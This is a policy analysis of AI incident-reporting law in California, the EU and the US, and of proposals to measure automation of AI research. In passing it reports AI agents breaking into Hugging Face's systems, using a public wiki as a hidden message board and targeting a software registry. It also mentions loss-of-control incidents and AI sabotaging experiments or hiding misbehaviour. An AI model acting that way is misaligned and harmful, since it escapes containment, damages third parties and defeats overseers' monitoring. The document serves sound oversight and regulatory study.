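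That is a good reason not to send everything to Sacramento, but it doesn't explain why the state should be unable to ask for anything. An office with five analysts could read the logs of one incident, or pick one assessment a quarter and ask for the tests behind it, and companies would write every summary knowing that officials might check it. The records could stay on the company's premises, which would address much of the security concern. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief first notice, with a thorough report after the emergency or when officials request one, backed by powers to investigate. Charnock and colleagues propose an easier way to inform the public: companies would publish a version of their confidential quarterly filings with the sensitive parts removed.

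The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the most detailed defence of California's approach on 10 November. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments regulating AI must either act before they understand the risks or wait until it may be too late, and that SB 53 eases this problem by producing evidence for later laws. It describes a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify the claims. This overstates the role of verification, because SB 53 provides few means for it. The report itself concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Of its 13 authors, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has become Anthropic's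 chief global affairs officer.

The Carnegie report also points out that much depends on choices California makes now, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. An agency that asks follow-up questions from the start may get answers without any new power, since companies will want to stay on good terms with it, but they would again be sharing that information voluntarily.

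### What California may change

Newsom ordered a review of the law on 18 September. He asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the summer's break-ins, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A panel of four experts advised on the recommendations, which he released on 18 November.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel would widen the range of incidents that companies must report and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. In 2026, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip nine days after finding it, which would meet the 15-day deadline but miss the 48-hour one. OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia and would have missed both. Neither event would count as a critical safety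 incident today, so the shorter deadline would cover events like these only if the definition were also widened.

Other recommendations would give the state better evidence. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that independent auditors would test models against the state's baseline standards throughout training, development and use. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The panel also proposed letting officials order an emergency shutdown, but this power would be of little use if the state learned of the emergency two weeks late.

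These proposals are for a legislature that returns on 7 December and a governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

OpenAI wants changes too, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August it asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The request addresses companies' failure to detect incidents, which reporting deadlines cannot fix. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but he also thought the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California could limit the harm to competition by applying the requirement only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold.

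### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, after the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge any that were not "minimally burdensome". The order also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), an executive order generally cannot displace a state law without an act of Congress. New York and Illinois enacted their laws despite the pressure.

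Congress could override state laws, which the order could not do. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that a draft Great American AI Act, which two House members released in June 2026, would adopt the states' approach to frontier models nationally and override certain state laws on AI development for three years. The proposed Frontier AI Act also has a three-year clause. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator with his own reporting bill, called three years "a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for one consistent standard in all 50 states.

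One federal office with the staff to analyse reports could serve governments better than three state offices, if companies had to report to it. But if Congress cancelled the state reporting requirements before a federal office was ready, developers would temporarily not have to report incidents to anyone in the United States.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can already designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. Once the developer declares that choice, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA cover more kinds of incidents than SB 53 does, but they set no deadline comparable to SB 53's 15-day deadline and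 would probably not qualify as written.

The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon hired a developer to build a model and the contract forbade the company to discuss it with outsiders, California might receive no internal-use summary for that model, even without new legislation from Congress.

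## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets officials demand the evidence behind a developer's report, which California's law does not. The EU also required incident reporting earlier than the American states. In July 2025, it and China were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

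General-purpose models are those that can do many tasks. Every company that puts one on the EU market must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Uuk 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The rules that matter most for visibility apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm that could affect the whole EU. They took effect on 2 August 2025, although models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce any of these rules until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach.

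### From the first notice to the model report

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The count is cumulative and, according to the Act's preamble, includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A company therefore cannot get under the threshold by splitting a training run in two or by generating the data with an older model.

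A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they will often know before training ends. A company that commits on 1 March to a run of 3 × 10^25 operations should notify by 15 March, even if the run starts in April. The developer can argue that its model should be an exception because it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results or the number of business users. This power offers some protection against the efficiency gains that have weakened the American threshold, provided officials know that the model exists.

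The Act leaves most of the remaining detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will identify risks, how much risk it will accept and who in the company is responsible. It then writes a report on each model, containing its risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets both documents, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise, and the public gets a summary at most.

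| Step | Deadline | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of crossing 10^25 operations | Two weeks after crossing, or after learning that the model will cross | Act |
| Safety framework | Complete within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days | Code |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report arrives by release | Code |
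| Updated model report | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Code |
| Serious-incident report | "Without undue delay" | Act |
| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident | Code |
| Later incident reports | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that | Code |

The model report is due only at release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. With a model like that, officials might know from the first notice that a large model was in training but have no account of what it could do while staff were using it. Similarly, if a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its last report, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market, but that deadline does not apply to a version kept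 inside the company.

### Which incidents count as serious

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm also reports broad industry complaints that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The definition was written for AI systems in use and is hard to apply to a model that misbehaves in its developer's laboratory.

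The Code is more specific. Its deadlines run from the moment a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

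California's law, by contrast, covers stolen weights only once someone is hurt. A signatory to the Code also reports more than the "short and plain statement" California requires. It describes the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, and adds any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss on its own does not require a report. The signatory keeps the records for at least five years.

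The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is weaker than a safe harbour because officials can still use the facts in the report.

### Signing the Code and refusing to

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

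The Act still requires Meta to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. But Meta has no five-day deadline and does not have to give the AI Office a model report in the Code's form. Instead, it must show that it complies by other means, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission warned companies in this position to expect more requests for information and access, since the AI Office would understand less about how they were complying. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

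### What the AI Office can demand

In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) sets out the office's powers in four steps. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must provide access, and the office can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Article 93 lets it order a company to fix problems or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 provides for fines, including for companies that ignore a request, answer it misleadingly or refuse access.

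A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A start-up with no revenue could owe up to €15 million for hiding an incident, whereas it would owe nothing under California's act.

Enforcement against model developers began on 2 August, as scheduled. An amending package called the AI Omnibus did postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Procedural rules that followed on 10 August cover how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts and how a case that may end in a fine proceeds, according to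 the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The title could mislead, because Article 91 obliges the developer of a general-purpose model to reply. By contrast, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

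One set of requests, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. US federal officials who found such documents insufficient could only have asked the companies again.

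According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission went back to both companies in November to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. As far as the public record shows, the AI Office has used only the first of its powers. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

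### The Hugging Face breach under EU law

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about their summer incidents before telling the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and published on 21 July. If the officials are right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day, well within the Code's five-day limit. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post", as 高 reports. The officials, whom OpenAI would have contacted, contradict this.

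It is less clear whether OpenAI thought it had to tell them. Financial Express describes both companies' briefings as voluntary, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats OpenAI's notice as a report under the Act. They could both be right, since a company can brief officials voluntarily and file a formal report later. The duty to report already existed in July, and OpenAI had signed a Code that specifically mentions cyberattacks, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report. Hugging Face had also already disclosed the incident publicly, so OpenAI had little to gain from keeping quiet.

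*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The wording of the rules supports this conclusion. The agents broke into another company's production systems, which looks like one of the cyberattacks in the Code. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network, OpenAI could have argued that none of the harms listed in the Act had occurred. A company that had not signed the Code would have had a better argument for not reporting even the Hugging Face breach, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the damage to property was modest.

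OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it reads the duty narrowly. It did not report the German wiki that its agents used as a message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI also filed no formal report on RubyGems, a software registry that its agents had targeted in May. The independent researchers who made that episode public said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. If OpenAI is right, there may have been no serious incident to report, but the AI Office first had to hear of the episode from someone else. As late as 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

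Article 2 of the Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the coverage say this exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official took a different view, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On this reading, the rules begin to apply only if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico says this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

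The official's reading has some support in the text, because the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But the Act defines those as tests that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one. The exemption also applies only to models that are not yet on sale, so OpenAI could not rely on it for any of the agents' models that customers could already use.

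If the Commission wins this argument, the law will cover a test only after it has gone wrong. A developer would have no obligations for an unreleased model that nearly escaped, and the AI Office would learn that containment was weak only after it had failed.

### Models that never leave an American company

The Act covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, which gives the AI Office a point of contact. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that is not for sale and is used only by the developer's own staff outside the EU, for example in San Francisco.

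Under the preamble, a model that a company builds into its own product counts as being on the market unless the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose an unreleased model writes the training code for a chatbot that Europeans can buy. The company would call this internal research. The AI Office could argue that the model was essential to the product. But the model is not part of the chatbot, and a preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles.

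For models that eventually go on sale, the AI Office can also examine the period before release. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development, release and use. Officials could therefore ask OpenAI how it had contained a model during training, but only once that model was on the market. A company that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, stays outside the Act unless one of its models gets out and the Commission's theory holds.

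### Objections from industry and from safety groups

Meta said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage AI development in Europe. The worry is reasonable, because the AI Office will hold unredacted safety reports from most of the leading developers, and one leak could help both competitors and attackers. The Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and the Code lets companies remove sensitive details from anything they publish, but neither safeguard would undo the damage from a successful theft.

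Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size, although preparing separate paperwork for every jurisdiction wastes engineers' time. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that the EU should make its reports easy for other regulators to reuse, so a developer can prepare one set of documents for several governments.

Virkkunen argues that the rules are needed because competition has become so fierce that companies may release products without enough testing. According to TVN24, she told reporters that developers have already lost control of their own services. The Commission also says the Act gives companies legal certainty, which is hard to reconcile with a reporting duty whose central term, "serious", nobody can define with confidence.

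Safety groups think the rules require too little. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident, and that current reporting regimes do not reliably spread lessons from incidents across the industry. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose its investigators and agreed the limits of their work with them. The AI Office could appoint independent experts under Article 92 but is not required to. The Act also does not require the Office to share what it learns from one developer's incident with other developers, and the Office's confidentiality duties make officials cautious about doing so. Sharing a short account without the company's name or technical secrets would avoid most of that difficulty.

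An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises in the November newsletter, makes the more basic criticism that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares before enforcement began that the first three to six months, of which four have now passed, would probably set the tone for years.

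### Forty people and ten companies

Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. At the end of July the EU announced that it had added 38 people to the office, Financial Express reports. The figure of 140 may already include some of them.

Forty people for the ten or so companies that received safety questions is about four per company. If all 38 newcomers were in addition to those forty and all worked on safety, there would be nearly eight per company. That is enough to read model reports closely and ask good questions, but far too few to repeat a developer's tests or search its logs. Anthropic's first review alone covered more than 141,000 test runs. The same office also checks copyright compliance at 20 to 30 other companies and supervises AI systems that developers build on their own models.

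The office can get help from a scientific panel, whose members mostly work in academia and sign confidentiality declarations. Panel members can alert the office to a dangerous model, and an alert can lead to an evaluation. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss the year's losses of control. But the experts serve part-time and depend on what the office shows them.

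Virkkunen has acknowledged that the most advanced models are getting harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them takes rare expertise and a lot of time. Along with the August questions, her officials therefore sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models.

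## Reporting on how far AI research is automated

California's internal-use summaries and the EU's model reports can both include information about research automation. Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice asks companies to describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But neither set of rules specifies which figures a company must report. A developer can write that its researchers make wide use of AI, a statement officials cannot compare with its previous filing or with another company's.

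The automated share of AI research can change quickly. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anthropic has reported that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Officials who reviewed the company every March would have the 1% figure on file until March 2027.

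### The case for a separate filing

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a federal law that would cover five areas of risk, including biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and the automation of AI research. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* requires a separate disclosure programme only for research automation. ARI gives three reasons. Automated research could speed up the other four dangers, possibly faster than officials can revise safety standards and examine companies. People also oversee less of the research as AI does more of it, so a reporting duty will be harder to establish later. Finally, companies hold the evidence on whether automation leads to runaway progress or stalls, and they have reasons to keep it private.

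Chan, Winter and colleagues describe what that evidence would need to settle. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Whether one is possible depends partly on r, the returns to research effort. Suppose AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Then r is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling that total makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.7, the software becomes only about 1.6 times as efficient, and progress slows.

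Estimates from three subfields of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9, though the data are limited. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But something else might well hold it back. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause explosive progress. Nobody outside the companies can settle this, because a better estimate of r requires knowing how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers.

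Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to send standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the paper's 22 authors, so at least some senior people at companies that would have to report see a case for the requirement.

### ARI's filings

ARI based its timetable on the reports that publicly traded American companies make to investors. These companies file accounts every quarter on Form 10-Q and report certain major events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Under ARI's plan, a developer would likewise report on its research automation every quarter and disclose any material change within four business days of discovering it.

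The filings would centre on measures that an auditor can check against records, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Companies could add their own estimates, for instance of how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's autonomous output a person examined, and whether that review met a fixed test of meaningful oversight. The test asks whether:

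- people can and do step in before the AI's work feeds into other research
- the volume and speed of the work leave a supervisor able to assess each automated action
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to check that the system is safe
- the review rules keep people in material control of autonomous decisions

A supervisor who receives 480 code changes in an eight-hour day has one minute to review each. The log might show that a person approved every change, but it would be hard to argue that the person had assessed each one.

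The government would hold the filings in confidence, and freedom of information law would not oblige it to release trade secrets. Under ARI's proposal, companies would have to publish summaries only of the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The government would also publish a regular report combining information from all the companies. Companies would have to keep the underlying records, and a puzzling filing could lead to an inspection by the government examiners ARI also proposes.

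A developer would face penalties for knowingly making a false statement or failing to keep the records, but not for mistakes it found and corrected in good faith. ARI also promises that no developer would be penalised "for a truthful disclosure alone". If an honest filing showed that a company had broken its own safety framework, however, the regulator could still act on the breach and impose heavier reporting duties. This limit is reasonable, since a company should not be able to excuse a violation by reporting it, but it leaves companies with some reason to describe awkward facts vaguely.

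ARI leaves the measurement rules and exact deadlines to the regulator. The definition of a material change will matter a great deal, because the four days begin only when the company discovers one. The regulator could make the definition harder to dispute by setting a numerical threshold, such as a rise of five percentage points in the autonomous share of computing power.

The plan covers developers that have trained, or started to train, at least one model with 10^26 or more operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would probably cover Anthropic. But a new developer that automated its research very successfully might learn to train efficiently enough to build a frontier model without ever having to file. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a capability test.

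In October, ARI proposed a framework for disclosing how companies use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force was working out how the government should deal with developers.

### What goes to officials and what goes to everyone

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed list of possible measures. It describes 14 and assesses how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be. It suggests four for confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

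The easiest of the four to collect is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If AI does more of the work that people used to do, the share should rise. Accountants already have the figures needed to calculate it, and it reveals little about a company's techniques. But the share also rises if chips get more expensive or the company starts an unusually large training run. Officials could partly separate these explanations by using another of the four measures, which is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal use of AI and serving customers. Growth in internal use relative to customer use would point towards automation. Companies already track this division closely, but competitors could learn a great deal from it.

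The other two are harder to collect. One is a staff survey on how far AI shaped major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, with questions about whether it proposed the options or made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged. Staff may want to play down the AI's role. The other is a count of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, such as by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. A low count may only mean that monitoring is poor.

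Charnock and colleagues focus on internal models rather than on research as a whole, and they separate public from private information within each subject. A company would tell the public broadly what its internal models do, such as writing code or generating training data. It would tell regulators or trusted outsiders which parts of the training pipeline the models work in and how autonomously. It would also tell regulators how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay.

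| Proposal | In confidence | In public |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Autonomous share of computing power, share of output reviewed, quality of review, material changes | Summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight; a government report combining all companies |
| Charnock and colleagues | Detailed use of computing power, place of models in the training pipeline, degree of autonomy | Test scores, broad types of task, simplified figures on computing power |
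| Chan, Padarath and colleagues | AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, distribution of computing power, capital share | No fixed list, but they rate test scores and staff surveys as the least sensitive |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | Breakdown of research spending, bottlenecks, extent of automation, pace of progress, oversight, incidents | No separate list |

The proposals agree that detailed figures on computing power should stay confidential, partly for competitive reasons. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company announced a large shift of computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. California's expert panel recommended in November that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Publishing those figures in full would conflict with the proposals, but disclosing them only to state officials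 would not.

None of the measures gives much warning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that most of them record automation that has already happened. They also describe a case in which the figures would be misleading. AI might do almost all of a company's research except one task that only people can do, such as choosing the overall direction. The filings would show very high automation but no great acceleration. If AI then learned to do that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the measured share of automation barely changed.

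Officials would also have to decide how to respond to a worrying number. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily publish some measures of this kind, including staff productivity and how often people intervene in an AI's work. Neither has set a level for these measures at which it would limit automation, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). ARI would require every developer's safety framework to include such levels, and developers would have to report in a material-change filing any response the change triggered.

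### Two quarters at an invented company

Suppose a developer files the following figures. All of them are invented, and a "unit" is an arbitrary amount of computing power.

| Invented figures | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | 100 units | 150 units |
| Computing power for autonomous work | 10 units | 30 units |
| Outputs of autonomous work | 40,000 | 160,000 |
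| Outputs that a person examined | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Hours that people spent examining them | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Research spending on computing | $600 million | $900 million |
| Other research spending | $400 million | $400 million |

The share of computing power used autonomously has doubled, from 10% to 20%, and the amount used autonomously has tripled. The capital share of spending has risen from 60% to 69%. Other spending is flat, so the company has probably not hired many more people to keep up with the increase.

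The review figures are more worrying. People examined half of the outputs in the first quarter and a fifth in the second. The number that nobody examined rose from 20,000 to 128,000. The average time reviewers spent on each output they examined fell from 30 minutes to 15. An official would want to know which outputs went unexamined and whether any of them changed the code that trains the next model.

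The official still could not tell whether the company's research was going faster. Autonomous work produced about 5,300 outputs per unit of computing power in the second quarter, up from 4,000. The AI may have become more efficient, or it may have split its work into smaller pieces. To find out, the official would need test scores for the company's newest models, including unreleased ones.

The same company could hide most of this without a false statement if the rules were loose enough:

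- **Redefining autonomy.** It asks an employee to click "continue" once an hour on two-thirds of its autonomous jobs and calls those jobs "assisted". Its autonomous computing power falls from 30 units to 10, and the reported share falls from 10% in the first quarter to 6.7% in the second.
- **Enlarging the total.** It counts a large training run of 150 units as research. Autonomous work is now 30 units out of 300, or 10%, the same as in the first quarter.
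- **Bundling outputs.** It groups the 160,000 outputs into 16,000 batches of ten. The people who examined 32,000 outputs could have looked at two in each batch, so the company reports that people reviewed every batch.
- **Choosing what to emphasise.** It states that the number of outputs under human review rose by 60%, which is true.

The defences take fairly little effort. The regulator can define what counts as an output and as an autonomous job, require totals as well as percentages, and require any company that changes its method to recalculate the previous quarter using the new one. In this example the reviewers' hours are the hardest figure to disguise, because they come from payroll and scheduling records that the company keeps for other reasons. An inspector could also pick 100 jobs labelled "assisted" and read the logs to see what the human did. Without the right to inspect those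 records, a regulator would depend on each company to classify its own work fairly, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No government has yet received filings like these, but METR has done a more thorough review at one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

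METR published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

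The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR also cautioned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

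Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released, so anyone who looked only at released models would have underestimated the pace. Anthropic had finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

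METR's work supports ARI's preference for figures that an auditor can check. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this figure as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report was too small and too loosely worded to show much about risk.

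But the case also shows a weakness in ARI's main measure. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI sped up their work mostly by assisting them, with fully autonomous contributions still playing a smaller part. The share of computing power spent on autonomous work could therefore have stayed fairly low while the company's progress doubled in speed. A filing would also need to cover assisted work and the results of the research, including test scores for models that nobody outside the company can use.

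Such reporting would also need skilled readers. METR spent roughly 28 weeks of one person's time on Anthropic and still changed its mind several times about what might slow the company down. A government would need about 21 full-time analysts to repeat the exercise for ten companies every quarter. A regulator could fully review each company once a year and compare figures in between, but it could not expect a short quarterly form alone to show how far AI research is automated.

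### Most of the best evidence stayed secret

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions included METR's analysis of what might hold back further progress, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

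In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted details of what was driving the acceleration because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right decision.

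The second reason is serious, because few safety advocates would want Anthropic to publish a method that doubled the speed of AI research. But deleting such details also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell how many deletions were made for each purpose. The reason is a much weaker objection to a confidential report to a government that does not build competing models, though the government would still have to protect the report from leaks and theft.

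Anthropic had also written two versions of its August risk report, one for the public and a fuller one that METR could read. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

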